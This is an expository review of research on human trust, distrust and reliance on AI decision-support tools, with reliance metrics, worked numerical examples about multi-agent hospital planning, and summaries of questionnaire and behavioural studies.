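# Trust and the Use of AI Decision Support: When Distrust Holds Up Decisions

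## What it means to trust an AI recommendation

AI decision support is software that recommends or predicts while someone else makes the final decision. Doctors use it when screening for breast cancer, and banks use it when deciding on loans. The advice has no effect until somebody acts on it, and much of the research assumes that people act on advice when they trust the adviser. How far that is true depends a good deal on how one defines trust and a good decision.

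In 2024 Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, gave its clinicians a button that sent the notes of the current visit to a large language model and returned comments. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's own quality team audited 100 randomly selected cases, gave 85 of the model's replies one of the top two marks on a five-point scale, and judged none of them unsafe. Yet the team's notes describe many cases in which a clinician asked for comments midway through a visit, received correct ones that named something they could do for the patient, and finished the visit without changing the record.

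Some of these clinicians may not have trusted the software, but distrust cannot explain every case in which its advice changed nothing. A later version of the tool shows a red pop-up for serious problems, which the clinician must acknowledge and may then ignore. Korom and colleagues list three possible reasons why a red alert might change nothing: the clinician did not see it, did not read it, or decided against acting on it. Distrust could lie behind the deliberate refusals, and behind some of the unread alerts too, since people stop reading what they expect to be useless. But it cannot explain another obstacle, which Penda found when it talked to staff. Some clinicians wrote up their visits afterwards, so the patient might already have gone to collect the medicines before the advice arrived.

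### Trust, reliance and distrust

Trust is the expectation that an adviser will perform well enough for someone to rely on it when a mistake would have consequences. A film recommendation hardly calls for trust, because a bad one wastes only an evening. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses a similar definition from John Lee and Katrina See (2004), who describe trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability".

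Reliance means acting on an adviser's output, whatever one feels about it. Researchers can observe reliance directly because it is behaviour, but they have to infer trust or ask people to report it, and what people report can differ from what they do. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who does not trust the bank's adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option. A person can also trust an adviser in general and decide that a particular piece of advice is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much.

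Verification lies between trusting and refusing, and means spending time or money to check an adviser's output before acting on it. It reduces trust almost by definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, the more someone monitors and constrains another person, perhaps beyond a certain threshold, the less they trust that person. A pharmacist who checks every dose the software proposes against a reference book before dispensing it gets some use out of the software but trusts it very little, and arguably relies on the book instead.

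Distrust is more than the absence of trust. The philosopher Katherine Hawley does not rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but it would be wrong, even offensive, to say that she distrusts them to do it, because they never undertook to. On her account, as D'Cruz sets it out in *Trust and Distrust*, to distrust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and still not rely on them to meet it. Where there is no commitment, neither trust nor distrust fits. Hawley (2015) gives a more everyday example in *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence*. If she trusts a colleague to remind her of a meeting and the colleague doesn't, the fault is her own.

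A person cannot both trust and distrust someone in the same matter, but can do neither, which is how D'Cruz describes his attitude to his colleagues as financial planners. Applied to software, *lack of trust* means having no settled expectation that it will perform well, while *distrust* means expecting it to fail or mislead. A nurse lacks trust in a new sepsis alarm on her first day with it and distrusts it after forty false alarms.

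The fit with Hawley's account is imperfect. Software makes no commitments, though its makers do, and this lack of commitment supports the objection that trust is the wrong concept to apply to software. Hawley's account of distrust also requires less than an expectation of failure. In a line that D'Cruz quotes with approval, she holds that distrust "does not require confident prediction of misbehaviour". A patient may distrust a doctor out of a general suspicion of inattentiveness without foreseeing any particular lapse. D'Cruz also imagines someone with a difficult court case who turns down a nephew fresh out of law school, doubting his experience but not his commitment. Whether that is distrust is debatable, but doubt about competence is the ordinary case with AI advisers, so a usable definition has to include it.

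The distinction matters in practice because a track record may be enough for a newcomer who lacks trust but do little for someone who has become actively suspicious. The National Academies committee's working hypothesis is that suspicion is a different mode of thinking from looking for reasons to trust. The committee notes that many studies do not measure the two separately. A low trust score could therefore come from the nurse on her first day or the nurse after forty false alarms.

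Trust can be too high as well as too low. *Calibrated trust* matches how reliable the adviser is. In 1997 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the two ways people fail to match their use of automation to its reliability. *Misuse* is relying on automation more than its performance warrants, for instance by failing to monitor it. *Disuse* is neglecting or switching off automation that would have helped. For a single piece of advice, *over-reliance* means accepting advice that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting advice that is correct. An *override* is a recorded decision that departs from the system's recommendation. The record alone does not show whether the override was under-reliance or prevented a mistake.

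All this assumes one person and one adviser. A *multi-agent system* is a group of people, AI agents or both whose decisions depend on one another's outputs. An *AI agent* is an AI system, now usually one that runs on a language model, that chooses actions as well as giving answers. In a hospital, for example, one program might forecast admissions, another might use the forecast to assign beds, and a duty manager might approve the plan. If the forecast is badly wrong, the manager has good reason to doubt the bed plan. If she also begins to doubt a program that schedules nurses without using the forecast, this is *spillover of distrust*, in which distrust caused by one agent's failure extends to agents that did not fail.

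Distrust can also spread from one task to another, even with a single adviser. D'Cruz observes that a person who distrusts somebody to do the wiring will tend to distrust them with the plumbing as well, because anyone who offers to do work beyond their skill probably does not know where their skill ends. He thinks trust stays within a narrow domain much more easily. It is harder to say how distrust spreads through a whole network, and the National Academies committee warns that studies of pairs cannot capture it.

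### Three strengths of the claim

The idea that people need to trust an AI adviser before they can act well on its advice has three versions that differ in strength, and evidence for one does not necessarily support another.

- *Necessity:* trust is necessary for acting on advice.
- *Uptake:* distrust makes people use correct advice less.
- *Outcome:* distrust makes the final decisions worse, or later.

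The client who follows the bank adviser without trusting him is a counterexample to the literal claim that trust is necessary for acting on advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also cites several earlier studies as showing that people may accept AI advice despite reservations about the system. A weaker claim could still hold, for example that people rarely act without trust, or that they do so only after verifying the advice, under orders, or because they have no alternative.

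Testing the uptake claim requires comparing people who distrust an adviser with people who don't, when both receive the same correct advice. Ideally the researcher creates the distrust, for example by showing some participants a failure, because people who already distrust the adviser may differ in other ways. They may know more about the task, and that knowledge could explain both their distrust and their refusal to follow the advice.

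Assessing the outcome claim also requires knowing how often the advice is wrong, how well people do without it, and how much harm a delay does. The outcome claim does not follow from the uptake claim, because someone who distrusts a bad adviser may reject some good advice and still do much better overall.

### Four outcomes when the person and the AI disagree

Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the person would have done without the advice. Schemmer and colleagues therefore use a two-step procedure from older research on human advisers. The person first answers alone, then sees the advice and gives a final answer.

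When a person's first answer matches the AI's advice, we can't tell whether they relied on it, because they may have followed the AI or may simply have held the same opinion. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) excludes such cases for that reason in an experiment where participants decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The informative cases are disagreements in which either the person or the AI is right. One of them always is when there are only two possible answers, but both can be wrong when there are three diseases to choose from. These informative cases have four possible outcomes, shown here with numbers from a worked example.

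| First answer | AI advice | What the person does | Outcome | Cases out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Adopts the advice | Correct reliance on the AI | 36 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance | 34 |
| Right | Wrong | Adopts the advice | Over-reliance | 6 |

The clinician in Nairobi who received a valid correction and left the notes unchanged belongs in the row for under-reliance, whatever the reason was.

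Two rates summarise the table. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of correct advice that people adopt when they were first wrong:

correct reliance on the AI ÷ (correct reliance on the AI + incorrect self-reliance)

*Relative self-reliance* is the share of wrong advice that people reject when they were first right:

correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who scored 1 on both would pick the right side in every disagreement.

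In the example, the person and the AI disagree 100 times. The AI is right in 60 of these cases and the person adopts its answer in 36, so relative AI reliance is 36 ÷ 60 = 0.60. The person is right in the other 40 and keeps their own answer in 34, so relative self-reliance is 34 ÷ 40 = 0.85. This makes 36 + 34 = 70 final answers right. Always following the AI would have produced 60 right answers, and never following it would have produced 40. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports both rates along with accuracy over the cases of initial disagreement, which here is 70%.

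The person in the example under-relies quite heavily, losing 24 correct answers that were there for the taking, and still does better than someone who obeys the AI every time. The 34 wrong recommendations that she turned down more than pay for the 24 good ones that she missed. If *p* is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, then

share of right final answers = *p* × relative AI reliance + (1 − *p*) × relative self-reliance

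which here gives 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.70.

Now suppose the same person grows more suspicious of the AI. She adopts only 30 of the 60 correct recommendations but rejects all 40 of the wrong ones. Her relative AI reliance falls from 0.60 to 0.50, as the uptake claim predicts, but she still gets 70 answers right. If her suspicion were less selective, and she adopted 18 of the 60 and rejected 37 of the 40, she would get only 55 right, fewer than the 60 she would get by following the AI blindly. The effect of distrust on the final decisions therefore depends on how selective it is.

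But a person can follow an adviser selectively only if its errors have a pattern that the person might learn to spot. Schemmer and colleagues call such errors systematic and distinguish them from random errors, which have no pattern. If all of an adviser's errors are random, nobody can sort its good advice from its bad, and the best policy is to always follow it if it is better than the person on average, and never if it is worse. Calibrated trust in the adviser's overall record is then enough. With systematic errors, a person can do better than either policy, but only by judging case by case, which takes more than an accurate sense of the adviser's average reliability.

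Real rates can differ greatly from those in the example. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 100 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive and then saw the AI's verdict without any explanation. They adopted correct advice in 29.59 percent of the cases where they had first been wrong, and rejected wrong advice in 71.87 percent of the cases where they had first been right. The researchers call this a severe share of under-reliance, and by the definition it is. But they had selected the reviews so that the AI was right on only half of them, while the participants were right on 55.5 percent unaided, so reluctance to switch made some sense. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants had the opposite problem and might have benefited from more distrust. They corrected wrong advice in 40.0 percent of cases when it came without an explanation and in 37.7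 percent when it came with one.

Neither rate measures how long a decision takes. A doctor who accepts a correct alert at once and a doctor who accepts it after twenty minutes of checking both count as relying on the AI correctly, but for some patients the delay is what matters. A study has to time decisions as well as score them to show that distrust delayed one.

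## Theory: how trust forms and when its absence stops a decision

Most theories of trust are older than today's AI. Management researchers developed them for employees and bosses, engineers for autopilots and factory controllers, and computer scientists for programs that hand tasks to one another. The theories agree fairly well about what makes one party trust another. But whether a lack of trust stops a decision depends largely on how much harm a mistake or delay would do and how much effort checking would take.

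### What trust rests on

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the trusting person, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. This willingness is closer to action than an expectation alone. They trace trust to three qualities that one person sees in another. *Ability* is skill in a particular domain, so a manager may trust an engineer with an analysis but not with a call to an important customer. *Benevolence* is wanting to do the trusting person good for reasons other than profit. *Integrity* is keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. People also differ in how readily they trust anyone, which matters most when they know little about the other party.

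A lack of any one of the three qualities can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee choosing a mentor. An able and honest mentor with no attachment to the employee might use what she confides about her mistakes to benefit the company at her expense. A devoted mentor who doesn't know what to say to whom could seriously damage her career.

Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust him with it. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she doesn't trust if a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her, or if she has no alternative. They conclude that cooperation doesn't require trust.

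Software, such as a hospital alarm, has no affection for anyone, so the theory must be adapted to fit it. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See use three counterparts that Lee and Neville Moray proposed in 1992: performance, process and purpose.

| Quality in a person | Counterpart in automation | What a nurse might ask about a sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what it does, and how reliably | How often has it been right on this ward? |
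| Integrity | Process: how it works, and whether that suits the situation | Which measurements set it off, and do they mean much just after surgery? |
| Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers built it, and whether people use it for that | Did they design it for adults, when this ward treats children? |

Trust based on several of these is usually sturdier than trust based on one. A nurse who knows only that the alarm has been right so far has little reason to keep trusting it when it fails. If she understands why it failed, she may keep using it for other patients.

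Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on. The Penda clinicians who wrote up their notes after the visit faced an obstacle of this kind.

Lee and See's review also does not support the idea that people who trust readily are simply gullible. In one experiment it cites, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4 percent of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 percent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do, though this still needs testing.

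That adjustment involves more than getting the average right. Suppose a forecast of hospital admissions is right 95 percent of the time in ordinary weeks and 70 percent of the time in holiday weeks, and one week in five is a holiday week. A manager who expects it to be right 90 percent of the time all year is calibrated on average, but she trusts it slightly too little in ordinary weeks and far too much in holiday weeks. Lee and See would say that her trust lacks *temporal specificity*. *Functional specificity* means distinguishing between the parts of a system, for example by trusting the forecast for the emergency department but not the one for maternity. *Resolution* is how strongly trust responds to differences in capability. Someone who trusts a program that is right 60 percent of the time almost as much as one that is right 95 percent of the time has poor resolution.

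Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone studied trust in research on software agents, where one program has to decide whether to hand a task to another. *Artificial Trust for Decision-Making in Human-AI Teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2023) describes their theory, in which trust consists of beliefs that inform the decision to delegate. The delegating agent believes that the other agent is competent to do the task, that the other agent will do it in the circumstances, and that the delegating agent depends on the other to some degree. A missing belief in dependence explains some refusals that look like distrust. A radiologist who reads a certain kind of scan as well as the software does may choose not to use the software because she doesn't need it.

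Centeio Jorge and colleagues want to apply the theory in reverse, so that an AI can estimate how far to trust a human teammate. Their main obstacle is that nobody has a true measure of a person's trustworthiness to test the estimates against.

### Turning a track record into a number

A program that has to choose between advisers needs trust as a number. One simple way to compute it is the *beta reputation rule*, which some AI agents use to rate one another:

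trust = (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

After nine successes and one failure, trust is 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83.

The rule follows from Bayesian statistics, which describes how evidence should change beliefs. Suppose a person who has not yet seen an adviser at work considers every reliability from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each success then makes higher values more likely, and each failure makes lower values more likely. The updated belief is a beta distribution, and its average is the fraction above. An adviser with no record gets 1 ÷ 2, and a single success raises this to 2 ÷ 3 rather than to certainty.

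An adviser with 50 successes and 50 failures also gets 0.50. One more failure takes the newcomer from 0.50 to 0.33 but leaves the veteran at just under 0.50. Distinguishing a lack of trust from a settled expectation that the adviser will be wrong half the time therefore requires knowing how much evidence the number is based on, as well as the number itself.

A failure can affect trust much more than a success does, even when nobody holds a grudge. After nine successes and no failures, trust is 0.91. One failure lowers it to 0.83, and the adviser then needs ten more successes in a row to bring it back to 0.91.

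The rule covers only what Lee and See call performance. It also lacks specificity, because it gives an old success on an easy task the same weight as a recent failure on a hard one. Finally, it depends on known outcomes. When a person rejects advice and never learns whether it was right, nothing is added to the record, so low trust can persist untested.

### When doubt stops a decision

Suppose a duty manager receives a plan for moving patients out of an overcrowded hospital. Five AI agents have each supplied one part, and the plan works only if all five parts are right. Carrying out a plan with an error causes a loss of 100 units. Checking a part causes a loss of 5 units, and always finds and corrects any error in that part. Doing nothing causes a loss of 30 units, because the overcrowding continues.

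If each agent is right with probability *r*, and the errors are independent of one another, the expected cost of acting after *k* checks is

5*k* + 100 × (1 − *r*^(5 − *k*))

where the first term is the price of the checks and the second is the risk from the parts that remain unchecked. The agents' true reliability is 0.97, but the manager believes that it is 0.90.

| What the manager does | Expected cost if reliability is 0.97 | Expected cost if reliability is 0.90 |
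|---|---|---|
| Acts without checking | 14.1 | 41.0 |
| Checks one part and acts | 16.5 | 39.4 |
| Checks two parts and acts | 18.7 | 37.1 |
| Checks three parts and acts | 20.9 | 34.0 |
| Checks four parts and acts | 23.0 | 30.0 |
| Checks all five parts and acts | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Does not act | 30.0 | 30.0 |

A manager who knew the true reliability would act at once, at an expected cost of about 14. This manager expects acting at once to cost 41, so she checks all five parts, at a cost of 25. Her doubt wastes about 11, but the patients are still moved.

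Now suppose the deadline leaves time for only three checks. She estimates that she would lose at least 34 by acting and 30 by doing nothing, so she does nothing. In fact, she would have lost about 21 by acting after three checks and about 14 by acting without any. Doubt stops the decision here because she can't check enough to make up for it and she expects to lose more by acting than by doing nothing.

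She thinks each agent is right nine times out of ten, so she doesn't distrust them in the sense of expecting them to fail. Lee and See use the word more broadly, for any trust that falls short of capability. By the beta rule, nine in ten is what she should believe if she has watched each agent do eight jobs and get all eight right, so a short record can stop the decision just as a bad one can. A manager who had seen eleven correct jobs from each would put the probability at 0.923 and would just about be willing to act after three checks. Reaching 0.97 takes 32 correct jobs from each.

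The more agents contribute to a plan, the more reliable each must be before the manager will act unchecked, because each agent adds another chance of error. If the whole plan came from one agent, she would act unchecked at any reliability above 0.70. With five agents she needs 0.93 from each, and with ten she needs 0.965. With twelve agents at the true reliability of 0.97, acting unchecked would cost about 31 and checking everything would cost 60, so even a perfectly calibrated manager would do nothing. A stalled decision therefore does not prove that anyone trusts too little.

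The effect of doubt also depends on whether it is concentrated in one agent or spread across several. Suppose the manager correctly believes that four agents are 0.97 reliable but expects the fifth to be wrong more often than not. She checks the fifth part and acts, at a cost of about 16.5. This is little more than if she fully trusted all five, because a single check removes her doubt. Mild doubt about all five, however, stops her from acting. Distrust that spills over from one agent to the others could therefore hold up a decision that would otherwise have needed only one check.

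The result in this example depends on the assumptions that the agents err independently and that checks catch every error. If the five agents make all their mistakes together, say because they draw on the same faulty database, the manager estimates a 0.10 chance that something is wrong. Her expected cost of acting without checking is then 10 instead of 41, so she would go ahead. If the errors are independent but each check catches only 80 percent of them, her expected cost is about 35 even after checking all five parts, and she does nothing even without a deadline.

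The manager's decision depends on costs as well as beliefs. If doing nothing cost 50, the same manager would check three parts and act, without trusting the agents any more than before. Mayer and colleagues describe this situation as a lack of alternatives.

Doubt is sometimes right. If the agents are 0.90 reliable but a trusting manager believes they are 0.97 reliable, she acts without checking and expects a loss of 14, but her average loss is 41. The doubter, who makes three checks and refuses to act, does better.

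### Too little trust, or trust in the wrong cases

The manager applies one belief about reliability to everything she sees. When an adviser's errors are systematic, a person can follow its advice about as often as they should but on the wrong occasions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish between losses caused by following advice too often or too rarely and losses caused by following it on the wrong occasions.

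Like Schemmer and colleagues, they work from the disagreements between the person's unaided answer and the AI's, and they call the share in which the person goes with the AI the *reliance level*. They then compare four scores:

- The *baseline* is the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI and never following it.
- The *benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how often each tends to be right in such cases, and picks the better bet every time.
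- The *constrained benchmark* is what the ideal decision-maker would score if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but could choose the cases.
- The *observed score* is what the person achieved.

The distance from the baseline to the benchmark is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sources of advice, and it serves as the unit of measurement:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

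discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − observed score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

In the earlier example, the AI was right in 60 of 100 disagreements. Suppose these cases fall into two recognisable kinds. The AI is right in 45 of the 50 routine cases but in only 15 of the 50 unusual ones. Always following the AI gives the baseline of 60 right answers. The ideal decision-maker follows it in the routine cases and ignores it in the unusual ones, which gives 45 + 35 = 80.

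The table scores the person in that example and her more suspicious version, the one whose suspicion was not very selective.

| | Follows the AI | Right answers | Constrained benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original person | 42 times | 70 | 73.6 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| More suspicious version | 21 times | 55 | 56.8 | 1.16 | 0.09 |

Reliance loss accounts for almost all of the damage in the suspicious version. A value above 1 means that, at that level of reliance, she could not have reached the baseline even by choosing perfectly when to follow the AI. She needed to follow it more often.

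This way of scoring also changes what counts as a mistake. The ideal decision-maker accepts five wrong recommendations among the routine cases. Under the definition used so far, all five are over-reliance, but Guo and colleagues don't count them as errors because she could not see anything that distinguished those cases from the other 45.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one of them, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with the help of an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed it more often than was ideal, but found that this hurt their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance much more. Warning these people to trust the AI less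 would have helped little. They needed some sign of when it was likely to be wrong, which in Lee and See's terms is a problem of specificity more than of calibration.

In an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan on deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it would have produced better results than they achieved with any form of assistance that included its prediction. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained only slightly from the participants' own answers. In the third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, people estimated whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own estimate before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's from the start.

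The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, because nobody can count how often the AI is right on reviews exactly like this one. For their main results, Guo and colleagues let the ideal decision-maker choose as if she knew how each recorded case had turned out. This overstates what anyone could achieve and probably exaggerates how many good opportunities people missed. They report that a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions. The method also covers only choices between two answers, so it can't assess a doctor who settles on a dose halfway between her own and the software's. Still, the general approach works in other settings, and economists have also compared radiologists with a Bayesian benchmark.

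The National Academies committee notes that studies disagree about whether calibrating people's trust improves their performance. It quotes Erin Chiou and John Lee's explanation that calibration makes no difference when a person and a machine do well and badly on much the same cases. In Guo and colleagues' terms, there is then little to gain from choosing between them. Chiou and Lee add that people may do well to rely on an AI that is worse than they are if this frees them for something more important. Doing so would lower their score on a benchmark that measures only the task at hand.

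### Acting without trust

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to the whole approach. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in fog with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool was well calibrated, since the tool was right about the distance, but that is very little evidence that she decided well. She might have done better to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or call a more experienced hiker.

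Deciding which path to take is a first-order decision, and deciding how to decide is a second-order one. The distinction comes from *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998), which lists eight strategies people use to avoid full deliberation each time. One is delegating to someone else, and Benk and Sokol count acting on AI advice as a form of delegation. The others are following a rule, applying a looser standard, keeping to a routine, starting from a presumption, taking a small and reversible step, using a rule of thumb, and simply picking, for example by tossing a coin. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit hold that rational people choose among these strategies to minimise the combined burden of deciding and of making mistakes.

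A presumption can let someone act when missing information would otherwise stall the decision. The rule "move the patients, except when the receiving hospital is full" and the presumption "move the patients unless you learn that the receiving hospital is full" lead to the same decision for a manager who knows whether that hospital is full. If she doesn't know, the rule leaves her with no justification for either moving the patients or keeping them, while the presumption lets her move them.

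Benk and Sokol also object to what calibration assumes. Judging whether someone's trust matches an adviser's reliability requires a right answer to score the adviser against. It also requires a fixed standard, although advice can change what the person wants, and a settled list of options and goals, although drawing up that list is often the hardest part of the decision. Decision theorists call problems that meet these conditions *small worlds*. In a *large world*, people don't know all the possible outcomes and can't find them out. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian decision theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply his own theory in large worlds. Benk and Sokol grant that Guo and colleagues' framework works well in small worlds, but say it works only because somebody has already defined the problem.

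Defenders of the benchmark have a good answer to part of this. Hullman, Kale and Hartline, two of whom also worked on Guo and colleagues' framework, compare a decision with the best response to the information the person had, not with how things turned out (*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, 2024). Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast makes rain likely has decided well even if the day stays dry. So the decision-maker never needs to know the right answer, though the researcher needs to learn the outcomes. A defender can also say that the hiker's real problem included the storm and the risk of injury, and that the tool solved a narrower one. Decision theory can express her real problem by counting injuries as well as minutes as losses.

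Hullman and colleagues limit their standard to decisions that involve uncertainty and whose quality researchers can score in the same way for everyone. Much of the existing research does not meet that standard. Of 39 studies that found fault with people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 had given participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best decision. Benk and Sokol take this as support for their view, since it shows how often researchers leave the problem underspecified. Hullman and colleagues want researchers to specify the problem properly, but Benk and Sokol fear that this would exclude the settings that matter most.

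The defenders' reply is convincing for problems such as finding a fracture on an X-ray, where everyone agrees on the aim and the correct answer usually becomes known. It is much weaker for a patient choosing between two treatments, whose priorities may change once she has lived with one of them. But Benk and Sokol's argument undermines the outcome claim in large worlds as much as it undermines calibration, because without some standard for a good decision, nobody can say that a person trusted an AI too little or that distrust made the decision worse.

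Its effect on the necessity claim is the same whoever wins that dispute. If delegating is one strategy among eight, a person who won't delegate to an AI still has seven others. In a later version of *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein (2023) says that when any delegate seems likely to err, a rule, a presumption or a series of small steps may take its place. The duty manager could move a few patients first. If that limited the loss from an error to 50, she would expect to lose about 20 by acting unchecked, less than the 30 she would lose by doing nothing, and she would act without changing her beliefs. Waiting can also be a strategy. Sunstein suggests that people who put off a hard choice are often delegating it to their future selves, who may know more.

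The claim that trust is necessary holds only under certain conditions. A person needs to trust an adviser to act on its advice if she can't check enough of it, can't limit the damage from an error, has no rule or presumption to act on, and could accept the consequences of doing nothing. Lee and See reached part of this conclusion earlier, writing that trust matters less in stable organisations that run on procedures, and more where events go beyond what the procedures cover.

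Reliability still matters when managers follow a rule, though. A hospital could tell its duty managers to carry out any plan the five agents produce, and a manager who doubted the agents would then act in time. Rules suit deadlines well because people do most of the thinking in advance. But somebody at the hospital has to judge beforehand that the agents are good enough. If their reliability later drops from 0.97 to 0.90, managers who follow the rule will keep acting, at an average loss of 41 each time, until somebody notices and changes the rule.

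## Questionnaires and surveys: what people say about their trust

The duty manager's doubt was easy to follow because it was expressed as a number, her belief that each agent was right nine times in ten. Researchers usually have to ask real people how much they trust an adviser. They can compare people's answers with their actions in an experiment, but when they survey thousands of people, they rarely observe any decisions.

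### What a trust questionnaire measures

Most trust questionnaires present statements about a system, such as "I can depend on its advice", and ask people how far they agree on a scale from 1 to 5. The average is the person's trust score. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) lists three established questionnaires: Human-Computer Trust (2000), the Trust Scale (2018) and Trust in Automation (2019). Some researchers instead write a single question of their own.

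The Human-Computer Trust questionnaire has separate groups of statements about, among other things, how reliable and competent the system seems, how easy it is to understand and how attached the user feels to it. Researchers often shorten a questionnaire to suit their experiment. Spillner and colleagues left out the statements about attachment, which concern longer periods of use, and those about different conditions of use, which their participants never experienced. These cuts are sensible, but two experiments can then report scores from the same questionnaire even though their participants rated different statements.

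The timing of the questions matters too. Before people have used a system, their answers reflect its reputation. Afterwards the answers also reflect what happened, including whether the AI happened to agree with them. *The Transparency Paradox* (2026) is a dataset from an experiment in which participants estimated an age, saw an AI's prediction and could then revise their estimate. They did this four times, and in the second round the AI made a deliberate error. The researchers measured reliance by the *weight of advice*:

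weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's prediction − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 30, sees a prediction of 40 and settles on 35 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. According to the description of the data, some participants gave the advice much less weight after the error but still reported high trust. A researcher with only the questionnaire might have concluded that the error did no damage. But the five trust questions came after the error, so the scores can't show whether trust had been higher before it.

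Some researchers avoid questionnaires and treat following advice as a kind of trust, which they call *demonstrated trust*. This makes the necessity claim true by definition, since nobody could then act on advice without showing trust in it. Raees and Papangelis argue for keeping trust separate from following advice. For their review, they chose 22 experiments from 729 search results because each used behavioural data to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately. Five also used the Trust in Automation questionnaire, and another four used a simple trust rating. Raees and Papangelis conclude that such ratings don't show whether people rely on an AI when they should. A person may give a high rating to a system that merely agrees with them, whether or not it is right.

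Even the behavioural measures differ. Ten of the experiments used what the review calls the traditional view, which compares only the AI's advice with the final answer. Suppose an AI gives a person wrong advice ten times on questions with two possible answers. In four cases she had already made the same mistake. In the other six her first answer was right, and she switched to the AI's answer once. On the traditional view she over-relied in five cases out of ten, or 50 percent. If the researcher counts only the cases in which her first answer was right, she over-relied in one out of six, or 17 percent.

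Thirteen of the 22 experiments measured over-reliance by that name, and only eight measured under-reliance, the error that distrust would cause. Twenty used novices as participants, mostly online workers. These 22 are the more careful part of the field, because Raees and Papangelis left out experiments that measured only how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer.

### Reported trust and behaviour in one experiment

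Spillner and colleagues measured trust and behaviour separately in the same people. They recruited 300 participants online, of whom 298 finished, and asked them to imagine working in a university's student support office. Each participant looked at the records of 15 students, including grades, family background and fee payments, and judged whether each student would graduate or was in danger of dropping out, in which case the office could offer extra support. A simulated AI gave a prediction for every student and was wrong about four. Participants did not learn how well they had done until the end.

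In the *one-step workflow*, participants saw the AI's prediction immediately. In the *two-step workflow*, they first gave their own answer, then saw the prediction and could change their mind. Half of each group also saw an explanation, which highlighted the three facts about the student that best supported the prediction. After all 15 decisions, everyone filled in the trust questionnaire. The average score was 3.22 out of 5, slightly above neutral.

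The correlation between people's trust scores and how often they agreed with the AI was 0.25, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in trust accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in agreement (0.25² ≈ 0.06). Trust scores typically varied by 0.63 points (one standard deviation), and participants who scored that much higher agreed with the AI only about 3 percentage points more often.

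Agreement is a crude measure of reliance, however. In the two-step workflow, participants' first answers were right 67 percent of the time, and the AI was right 73 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, they would have given the same answer in

0.67 × 0.73 + 0.33 × 0.27 = 0.58

of the cases before the participants saw any advice. Across the whole experiment, participants agreed with the AI in 73 percent of cases, so perhaps four fifths of that agreement required no reliance at all.

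The two-step workflow allows a better measure of how much people rely on the AI, because it records how often they switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. They switched 35 percent of the time. The correlation with trust was again 0.25, and a typical step up in trust went with a switching rate about 7 percentage points higher.

This is evidence against a strong version of the uptake claim, but it doesn't rule out a large effect of real distrust. Scores bunched around the middle of the scale, so few participants can have distrusted the AI strongly, and no one faced consequences for being wrong. The direction of influence is also unclear. The questionnaire came last, so some people may have trusted the AI because it had agreed with them.

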